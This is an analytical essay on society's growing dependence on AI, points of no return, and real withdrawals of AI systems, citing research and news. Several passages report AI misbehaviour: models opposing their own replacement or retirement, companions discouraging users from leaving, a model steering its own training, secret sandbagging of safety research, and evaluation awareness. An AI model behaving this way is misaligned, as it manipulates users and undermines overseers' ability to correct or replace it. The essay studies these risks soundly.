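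Researchers can train a related habit into a model on purpose. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a test case in which an assistant sometimes opposes its own replacement by citing transition risks or irreplaceable abilities. One way to probe for the cause is to give the model a bug report that describes the habit but stops just before explaining it. Such work helps test auditing methods, but it doesn't show that the habit arises by itself.

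AI companions come closer to fostering dependence in everyday use. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user and called the relationship irreplaceable. Some companions claimed that friends and family wouldn't understand the user as they did. Several people felt obliged to look after their companions. These chatbots discouraged users from leaving, but the interviews don't show that any of them was trying to avoid a shutdown. Training a product to keep people talking could produce the same behavior, even if the company didn't intend it.

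Companies test for related problems. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on sabotage motivated by self-preservation. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rated work less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when it was labeled as Claude's. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, discusses more worrying conduct, including a Claude model that tried to steer its own training and an OpenAI model that secretly did poor work on safety research. Neither case involved making people dependent. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, found that older Claude models often expressed a strong aversion to retirement and newer ones did so much less, but suspects that the newer ones have adapted in unhealthy ways.

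The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that models don't deliberately foster reliance, partly because they often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Most audits are also short conversations, which could miss this behavior because fostering reliance would take months and look like good service.

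### Whether dependence on aligned AI is harmful

Some would say that depending on AI is no worse than depending on electricity, as long as AI stays aligned with people. Cities can't function without electricity, yet few people feel controlled by it, and giving it up for the sake of independence would make almost everyone worse off. Christiano similarly holds that the production web is dangerous only to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

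Others regard lock-in as harmful in itself, even if nobody intended it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the important question is whether people could reverse a delegation in practice. People who can't reverse it can't correct a mistake or change their minds.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving a powerful AI the overriding goal of shutting itself down, while confining it so that it can't. If it escaped, it would shut itself down. But if the confinement worked for years, people might come to depend on the AI for their survival. It might then find a way to switch itself off, harming them without being hostile. People who compare AI to electricity could accept this point, since power cuts also kill people, which is why hospitals keep generators. So their comparison is a much better argument for relying on AI with a backup than without one.

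Suppose the drift grid's controller is aligned and runs the grid well for ten years. Its supplier then replaces it with a successor that passes the same tests but is misaligned. The comparison with electricity then fails because a new power station supplies the same current as the old one, while a new model may have different aims. Anyone who relies on that comparison needs every successor to be aligned. If each new version has an independent 98% chance of being aligned and the supplier releases two a year, the chance that all twenty versions released over ten years are aligned is about 67%.

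The example also poses a problem for the view that lock-in is harmful in itself. For ten years the country had cheap, reliable power, and its citizens were no worse off from day to day. But they had lost the ability to refuse the successor, and how much that matters depends on how likely a bad successor was. Much of the disagreement is therefore about that probability, although some people would value the ability to refuse even if they never needed it.

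Keeping the previous controller ready to run would be cheaper than staffing a control room, and OpenBrain survives the loss of Agent-4 in a similar way. But an operator that rents its controller may find that the supplier has retired the old version. Someone also has to notice that the new controller is dangerous, and asking the trusted old one might not be enough. When Migliarini and colleagues gave models real test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being replaced by its own maker's newer model in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude's results were better than Gemini's.

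In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers at OpenBrain trust a model called Safer-3 enough to let it design its successor, Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any person. They know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late. Some of them ask for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because its rival DeepCent is close behind.

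## What a point of no return is and whether there is one

Once OpenBrain lets Safer-3 design Safer-4, it may have passed what writers on AI risk call a point of no return. They disagree about who loses what at that point, and some doubt that there is a single such point.

### What people would lose

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was thinking partly about career plans. Ten years of training are little use for preventing a takeover if the outcome is fixed after eight years, even if AI does not take power until the twelfth year.

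One of Kokotajlo's examples is a superhuman AI that is still confined, while nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build their own. In another, persuasion software has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. The example closest to the dependence argument requires only weak AI. Many narrow systems work throughout the economy, their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. It would still be possible to switch these systems off, and society may not have lost any fallbacks, but the people who profit stand in the way. The example therefore supports the argument's third premise more than its second.

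Gabriel Alfour's essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. Shutdown becomes technically impossible at the hard point, when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. It becomes infeasible at the soft point, when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point will quite likely come first and is roughly as difficult to recover from.

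Elsewhere Alfour describes the soft point as the time when too little geopolitical will remains to switch the systems off. One reader noticed that this is a different definition. People might not want a shutdown because they would lose too much, or they might want one while their government fails to agree terms with a rival. Rebuilding fallbacks would help with the first problem but much less with the second.

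People may also be unwilling to shut AI down for reasons that have little to do with the withdrawal cost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering study, describes controllers who know they should take an AI system offline but won't. They may need its revenue, run vital services on it or answer to powerful investors. They may also have staked their reputations on the project and so resist admitting that anything is wrong. Lost revenue and failing services raise the withdrawal cost, but a threat to an official's reputation lowers their estimate of the probability of disaster. A shutdown could become infeasible even if the withdrawal cost stays the same.

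Losing control of an AI system doesn't always mean losing it for good. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions.
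- A bounded loss of control does great damage, which they put at upwards of about $1.4 billion, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would.

Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded, meaning people could lose control of AI and still get it back, and four are strict. But Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to interrupt. Heavy dependence might produce a moderate harm that nobody can stop, and that combination can't appear in their results. Their study also excludes the gradual loss of human influence.

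Their account of how control might be lost is closer to the dependence argument. They expect commercial and military pressure to push capable AI into critical work, with broad access, until society enters a "state of vulnerability". From then on, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. They consider it highly likely that such a failure would eventually follow, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

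That reasoning leaves open how long society would have. If the chance of a serious failure were 1% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. A society with good fallbacks could use those years to take back the access it had granted, while one without them might have to keep accepting the risk. Dependence could therefore make a temporary vulnerability a lasting one.

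### Who can no longer act

A critic of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of acting. The critic imagined a falling one-kilogram ball and a net that can catch it only while its momentum is below a certain limit. Gravity adds 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can withstand 19.6 units has to catch the ball within two seconds, and a net twice as strong has four. If the ball fell from 100 meters, it would land after about four and a half seconds, so a net slightly stronger than the second one could catch it at any time before it hit the ground.

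The point of no return depends on which safety net people buy, so they can't use it to decide how strong a net they need. It also depends on who is trying to stop. A hospital that has let its radiologists go may be unable to give up AI, while the national health service that runs it could still send staff from elsewhere. A country that can't stop alone might be able to stop as part of an alliance. A claim that it is too late is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and with what budget.

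Kokotajlo agreed and pointed out that the definition had always referred to a particular group of people and the influence they have now. On that reading, the point of no return can't already be in the past. A group that has lost nine-tenths of its influence will reach its point of no return only when it loses most of the remaining tenth. That definition may be right for planning a career, but it makes the term a poor measure of how much a society has already lost.

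The critic's deeper doubt was that influence probably doesn't run out at any identifiable time. In the critic's view, a little was lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop his other work to focus on the problem, and a little more when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo's post acknowledges that control might fade over several years and may already be fading. Stix and colleagues likewise call loss of control a creeping problem, because it may be hard to say when it happened.

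People can disagree about when the point of no return occurs even in a fictional scenario that spells out every event. *AI 2027* puts people's last plausible chance of control in December 2027, but one reader placed the point of no return two months earlier, when the committee decided to keep using Agent-4. The same reader suggested that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the point would have come even earlier, with decisions such as spending too little on alignment checks. The dates differ in who could still have changed the outcome. By December almost nobody could have, in October ten committee members could have, and before that a manager with a larger safety budget might have been enough.

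### Whether political will can return

Another reader asked how a lack of political will could mark a point of no return, since political will rises and falls. The reader suggested that a Chinese leader might conclude that superintelligence has to be stopped and force other countries to negotiate. Mass unemployment might also bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, or push politicians already in office to change their positions. The reader didn't find these scenarios pleasant, and conceded that four years between elections is a very long time given how fast AI is advancing.

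Alfour replied that the soft point comes when the institutions that might regulate AI are so captive that hardly any independent will to govern remains, not simply when nobody wants to regulate it. This answers the objection, but only by making permanence part of the definition. Whether institutions will become that captive is then a factual question, and the evidence so far mostly suggests that they haven't. Most American adults think AI is moving too fast, and the Commerce Department has shown it will act against a leading company. The best argument that capture could happen later comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who expect governments to need their citizens less as AI replaces taxpayers and soldiers.

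Political will may also return too late to help. Suppose a country loses interest in AI safety for six years, lets its fallbacks lapse, and then elects a government determined to switch the systems off. By then, the engineers who could run the fallbacks have retired. Training replacements takes years, so even a brief lapse in political will can leave a lasting obstacle to shutdown.

### Counting back from the danger

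The dependence argument can do without a moment at which all influence disappears. It needs the last date on which people could start rebuilding their fallbacks and finish in time:

last date to begin = date of the danger − time needed to rebuild

Suppose a country needs five years to train engineers who can run its power grid without AI, and dangerous AI arrives in 2031. The country has to begin training them in 2026 to have them ready in time. The off switch would work from 2026 through 2031, and nobody would notice anything unusual when that deadline passed. A country that could hire engineers from its neighbors might need only two years and could wait until 2029.

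Starting late is still better than not starting. If training proceeds steadily, a country that begins in 2028 will have three-fifths of the engineers it needs by 2031, perhaps enough to keep hospitals and water pumps running while factories lose power. But delay may make the training take longer, because the people who could teach the new engineers are also retiring. If each year of delay adds six months, a country that begins in 2028 will finish in 2034 instead of 2033.

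The point of no return is even harder to date because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to come in any year from 2029 to 2038. A country that starts its five years of training at the beginning of 2026 has a 20% chance of being caught unprepared. If it starts in 2028, the chance is 40%. Each year of delay adds ten percentage points, so no single year stands out as the last chance to start.

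The sooner the danger from AI comes, the less time society will have had to lose its fallbacks. If it came in 2027, when the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher, a country that needed five years to rebuild its fallbacks should have started in 2022, but hardly any essential service depended on modern AI then. Many services that use it today could presumably still rely on people who remember the old way of working. The dependence argument therefore fits best with a slower timetable, in which AI replaces people for ten or twenty years before anyone has a strong reason to stop it.

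### Why going back takes a bigger push

Some changes are harder to undo than to make, a property known as hysteresis. Suppose a hospital's radiologists cost $10 million a year. When the price of an AI service that can do their work falls below that, the hospital buys it and lets them go. If the price later rises to $12 million, the hospital keeps the AI, because recruiting and training a new team would cost $15 million. Spread over five years, that adds $3 million a year to the cost of human radiologists, so the hospital switches back only if the AI costs more than $13 million a year.

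At any price between $10 million and $13 million, a hospital that has already switched to AI keeps it, while one that never switched keeps its radiologists. Two hospitals facing the same price can therefore behave differently for years because one of them switched long ago.

Hysteresis alone doesn't create a point of no return. A government could remove the gap by giving the hospital $15 million. The hospital reaches a point of no return only if no available intervention is big enough, for instance because nobody is left to teach the skill.

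David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much else has been built around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Readers of Kokotajlo's post described the same two trends, saying that every day people can do a little less to steer away from catastrophe but understand a little better how to do it.

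The fourth premise of the dependence argument, that convincing evidence comes only after withdrawal has become too costly, is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma. Whether it holds depends on how fast the evidence builds compared with the cost of withdrawal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a disaster would cost 100 and a stop would remove half the risk. The withdrawal cost starts at 5 and grows by 5 a year, so the threshold credence starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year. An official initially estimates the probability of disaster at 5%. If new evidence raises that estimate by 15 points a year, it passes the threshold during the second year, and the official then has reason to stop. If evidence raises it by only 5 points a year, the estimate never reaches the threshold.

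Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a warning that evidence of a technology's harms may arrive only after the technology has become too difficult to remove. Better testing would produce that evidence sooner, and keeping staff in practice at the work AI does would slow how quickly AI becomes difficult to shut down.

### How dependence compares with other obstacles

Barnett lists dependence on AI as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining it, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

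| Reversing it would be | Ways of losing the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that become more capable when they run for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failed limits on research; societal dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical change |
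| Possible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI company influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett also marks which of these could cause or worsen others. Eight could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Dependence isn't among them and doesn't directly cause anything else on the list, but it worsens the development and release of dangerous models. It also strengthens the influence of AI companies, which in turn deepens dependence.

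Some of the other obstacles may be more serious than reliance on AI. One is algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 GPUs today, it would take about 400 in five years at the slowest of those rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Governments could then no longer find everyone capable of training such a model, even if every hospital and bank could manage well without AI.

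This possibility fits neither of Alfour's two points, because the obstacle is that too many people have the means to run the AI systems. The systems don't resist being turned off, and people may very much want to turn them off. The possibility also casts doubt on Alfour's view that a loss of will is likely to come first and be about as irrecoverable as a loss of ability. A society can slowly retrain its engineers, but it can't make researchers everywhere forget an efficient training method.

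The ratings are one researcher's judgments and include no probabilities or dates. An obstacle that is hard to reverse but almost certain to arise could matter more than an irreversible one that will probably never arise. Barnett also gives a single rating to dependence and public enthusiasm for AI, though enthusiasm might fade much faster than a lost workforce could return. The ratings apply to a halt to frontier training that lets people keep using existing models. Dependence would be a far larger obstacle for a government that wanted to stop all inference.

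Dependence on AI may do most of its harm by delaying restrictions. A government that fears angering people who rely on AI might postpone limits on research for five years. In that time, the methods would improve and the chips would become more widespread, and restraint could become technically impossible before the government acted.

### Acting before anyone can see the threshold

Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return to watch for. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may recognize a threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett advises them to act early and keep their options open.

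Economists have studied this kind of advice for half a century. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of land that nobody could later restore. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, because they can still decide whether to develop it once they know more. Economists call this quasi-option value.

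Fallbacks can have the same kind of value. Suppose a government thinks its AI systems have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost 100, and that stopping them would halve the risk. Stopping would cost 10 with fallbacks and 60 without them. Even if disaster were certain, a stop could save only 50, so a government without fallbacks would never stop.

The fallbacks are worth having if the government will learn in time whether the danger is real. In the one case in ten where it is real, stopping the systems prevents a loss of 50 and causes a loss of 10, for a net gain of 40. The fallbacks are therefore worth 10% of 40, or 4. If the government will never learn anything more, they are worth nothing, because it would leave the systems running with or without them. Stopping would prevent an expected loss of 5 but cause a loss of 10.

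Keeping the option is therefore valuable only if we expect to learn something. That creates a tension in the dependence argument, whose fourth premise is that convincing evidence arrives too late. Someone who is sure of that premise has no reason in this example to maintain fallbacks, unless they already think disaster is at least 20% likely, in which case they should use the fallbacks to stop now. But Barnett's advice rests on a different claim, that nobody can see when the option of stopping will disappear, and it doesn't require evidence of the danger to be late. If that evidence may come in time but nobody can see the deadline for using it, acting early makes sense.

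Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, however, people may learn some of what they need to know only by using it. That weakens the case for holding AI back altogether, since a hospital that refuses to use a system learns little about how it fails. The need to learn from use is no reason to let fallbacks lapse, because the hospital can keep its radiologists in practice while using the system.

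*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a company is too eager to expand a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, because it gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. The best safeguard is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has private reasons for caution, society does at least as well as if the regulator had been in charge.

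Their cap also has an advantage over a promise to halt everything if danger appears, because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway. A government that promised in 2026 to shut down its power grid's AI at the first sign of trouble might find in 2031 that keeping the promise would black out the country. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can ever scale the technology back. Their model shows what to do if dependence is permanent, but it isn't evidence that dependence will be permanent. The case for going slowly is weaker where people could scale AI back with moderate losses.

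Caution causes losses if the fear turns out to be mistaken. A slower rollout delays whatever good the technology would have done, which then comes too late for patients who die in the meantime. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent, for example when it requires equipment that has only one use. An engineer who spends five years learning to run a grid by hand also can't recover that time if the skill is never needed.

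Barnett's estimate that acting early would cost relatively little covers measures such as tracking chips, monitoring data centers and opening talks with China, none of which would help a hospital work without AI. Keeping a second workforce in practice to take over from AI across a whole economy would cost far more, and that expense would recur every year.

A government could reduce it by protecting only the most urgent work. In the example above, complete fallbacks are worth 4, so the government shouldn't buy them if they cost 5. Suppose it could instead spend 1 to keep enough trained people to run emergency rooms, water supplies and basic payments, and that this would lower the cost of a stop from 60 to 30. If the danger proved real, a stop would then leave the country 20 better off. A 10% chance of that is worth 2, which is twice the cost of the smaller precaution.

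## What happened when AI that people relied on was withdrawn

The withdrawal costs in these examples are invented. Real costs are hard to measure while the AI is still running, but since 2023 governments and companies have withdrawn several AI systems that people used every day.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT because, it said, OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. The block began the next day and ended on April 28, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

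The block was sudden and unrelated to how useful ChatGPT was, so researchers could treat it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and compared the change in Italy after the block with the change in the other two countries over the same days. This removes the effect of anything the three countries shared, such as the approach of Easter.

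On an ordinary day, about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organization released a new version of a program. On the first two working days of the block, the rate among Italians in this group fell by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly half. The paper's summary describes this as a fall of around 50% in output, which overstates it, because these users' total activity and broader measures of their output didn't change significantly. Among users who listed no organization, no measure changed significantly. The fall in releases had disappeared by the third working day and did not return.

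Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost those two days looking for ways around the block. The usual way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Searches about VPNs in Italy jumped on the first working day and then subsided over the next three. The researchers also estimate that use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9% that week.

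Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, followed more than 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' output, except that the chance of a user closing an issue (a bug report or request attached to a project) on a given day fell by about a third.

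Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, at least for a few days. On the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to get something done, and project owners accepted more of the code they submitted. ChatGPT's code was often wrong in 2023, and beginners may have wasted time on mistakes they were slow to spot. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

Four days is a short time in a software project, though. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered Italy's whole ChatGPT block, along with the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. It compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects and changes to code, by 6.4%, and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, Italian programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work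 9.6% more.

For someone who works five days a week, a 6.4% loss is about a third of a day each week. That matters, but most employers could put up with it for a month.

The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which implies that they lost the most without it. Both findings could be right, because the beginners' advantage in the shorter study was already shrinking by the third day and may have turned into a loss once they reached problems they couldn't solve alone. The longer study is the better guide to what people would lose in a shutdown, since a shutdown would probably have to last for weeks to remove a serious danger.

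A working paper on Italian companies' share prices during the month, summarized by Washington University in St. Louis (2023), concludes that the block hurt companies' productivity and changed how investors behaved. Share prices are an indirect measure, because investors may also have worried that Italy would restrict other technology.

All these losses are probably smaller than those a real shutdown of AI would cause. Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a popular assistant that completes code. Some presumably kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, although many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs or other models had distorted their results and concluded that any effect was small. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so the Italian block shows what happens when people lose AI that they use but don't yet depend on. Hardly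 anyone could have forgotten how to program in four months, and no company had yet closed a department because of ChatGPT.

### OpenAI retires GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI itself made the next withdrawal in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In a January announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model. Others were attached to GPT-4o, which had an agreeable, people-pleasing manner.

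These users had a replacement from the first day that was more capable by most measures, but they lost a familiar style and whatever they had built around it. That loss was enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision, even though it had complete control over the model.

OpenAI had little reason to keep GPT-4o withdrawn, so the reversal isn't strong evidence that the loss was large. Retiring an old model simplifies a product and frees some chips. In the threshold formula, the benefit of this withdrawal was small, so even a modest loss could outweigh it. A company that believed GPT-4o might cause a disaster would have had far more reason to ignore the complaints.

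OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o six months later, and announced the date two weeks in advance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users revolted again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. This time OpenAI went ahead, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

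That figure understates the opposition. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o by then, so the share among people who had the option must have been higher, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still hundreds of thousands of people. But most of those who could have kept using GPT-4o had already switched by choice. The extra six months probably did more to make the second retirement possible than OpenAI's attempts to persuade people.

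OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that programmers could still reach GPT-4o through the company's API, a paid connection that lets other software use the model. GPT-4o therefore never stopped running. If it had been dangerous, removing it from ChatGPT would have reduced the number of people exposed to it without ending the danger.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

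In 2026 the U.S. military had to give up Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which it had built into its most sensitive systems. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses in planning strikes. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

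Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published before any order, quotes an official who was sharply critical of Anthropic but conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly. The official said other companies' models were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

On February 27, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, PBS reported. The Pentagon then formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step Fortune (2026) called unprecedented for an American AI company. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a March memo that allowed the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's Claude after the six months where it was critical to national security. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude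 in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war after Trump's order.

The deadline then moved twice. It was originally August 27, six months after the announcement. A March 6 memo gave everyone 180 days, which moved it to September 2, and a nearly identical April 2 memo restarted the 180 days, which moved it to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces these changes and shows how slowly the order was passed down. The Air Force issued its own instructions, less than a page long, on May 21, seven weeks after the second memo. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9.

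Contractors had trouble finding out where they used Claude. Software companies buy services from one another, so a contractor's scheduling program might send text to Claude without the contractor knowing. Breaking Defense points out that even making an accurate list of what to remove can be complicated. The accounting firm that dropped its asset software also learned only afterward how much it had relied on it.

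Some users reportedly resisted giving Claude up. Some estimates for recertifying systems with a different model ran to 12 to 18 months. Recertification means checking again that a system is secure and reliable enough for military work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining people who rely on the old model takes much longer. Someone who has worked with one model for a year knows how to phrase requests and which mistakes to watch for, and has to learn both again with a new model.

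Most of the move away from Claude took about seven months. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month. On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open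 models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending a decision by his own department, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch between models. Michael also said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. If that is true, the delay may have helped by giving Anthropic's rivals time to catch up. An order in February to switch within a week would have forced the military to use models that its own official considered inferior.

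Another official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, was less satisfied with the Pentagon's AI. This official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official was mainly complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where staff can't build agents or connect AI to their email. Changing the model, even back to Claude, wouldn't fix that.

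The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted legally. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but the military could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, the appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It ruled two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

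Neither ruling required the Pentagon to take Claude back, so the withdrawal remained in effect. Michael has since called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. He proposes using several models, which would help the military if it lost one supplier but not if it lost access to AI altogether.

### When AI services go down

Outages take AI away without anyone deciding to withdraw it, and they have become much more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that monitors internet services, of 3.7 million problems that American users reported between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Ookla counted the days when one of four major AI apps drew more than ten times its usual number of reports. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of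 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

These figures measure complaints rather than harm. A fast-growing service will get more complaints about the same fault, so part of the increase may come from new users. Still, an office that used Claude every day in early 2026 had frequent practice working without it for a few hours at a time.

The most precise measurements of what people do during an outage come from the stock market, where every trade leaves a record. SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*, by researchers at Singapore Management University and their colleagues, found that trading in American shares fell by roughly 10% while ChatGPT was down. The eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023 lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and about two hours on average. They came on different days and at different times, so the market's usual patterns are unlikely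 to explain the fall. Trading fell more in the shares of companies that had just released news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

The university compares this with power cuts. Share trading falls by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut that affects 0.5% of American electricity customers. This doesn't show that investors depend on AI more than on electricity, because a ChatGPT outage affects every ChatGPT user and these power cuts affect only a small share of electricity customers. If the whole country lost power, trading would more or less stop.

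Small investors also traded less during ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that their trading volume was 5.6% lower and their number of trades 6.3% lower.

Outages are a poor guide to a long shutdown, even though they arrive without warning and leave people little time to find a replacement. An investor who can't consult ChatGPT at 11 a.m. can wait until 1 p.m. and lose very little. The hospital described earlier has ten radiologists who read 250,000 scans a year with AI and 100,000 without it. A two-hour outage would leave about 34 scans unread, and the staff could catch up with some overtime. After 30 days without AI, they would be more than 12,000 scans behind.

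A longer shutdown would also give people time to adapt. The hospital could postpone routine scans, borrow staff and bring back retired radiologists. After the first week, the harm per day would rise if the backlog grew faster than people found alternatives and fall if it grew more slowly, but no outage lasts long enough to find out which would happen.

### Switching supplier and doing without AI

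| Case | Who withdrew it | How long | Loss | What people turned to | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority | Four weeks | Between nothing measurable and 6.4% of programmers' output | Other AI tools, and VPNs to reach ChatGPT | Yes, until OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Until protests during the GPT-5 launch | A familiar style and ways of working | GPT-5 | No |
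| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | Permanent in ChatGPT | The same, for fewer people | Newer models, or GPT-4o through the API | Yes |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The U.S. government | Phased out over about seven months | None, according to Palantir; retraining and recertification | Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Yes |
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Nobody | About two hours on average | Roughly 10% of share trading | Mostly waiting, presumably | Not applicable |

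In almost every case people had another AI model to use, including in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models for less than three weeks. These cases mostly show how disruptive it is to switch supplier, and doing without AI could be many times more disruptive.

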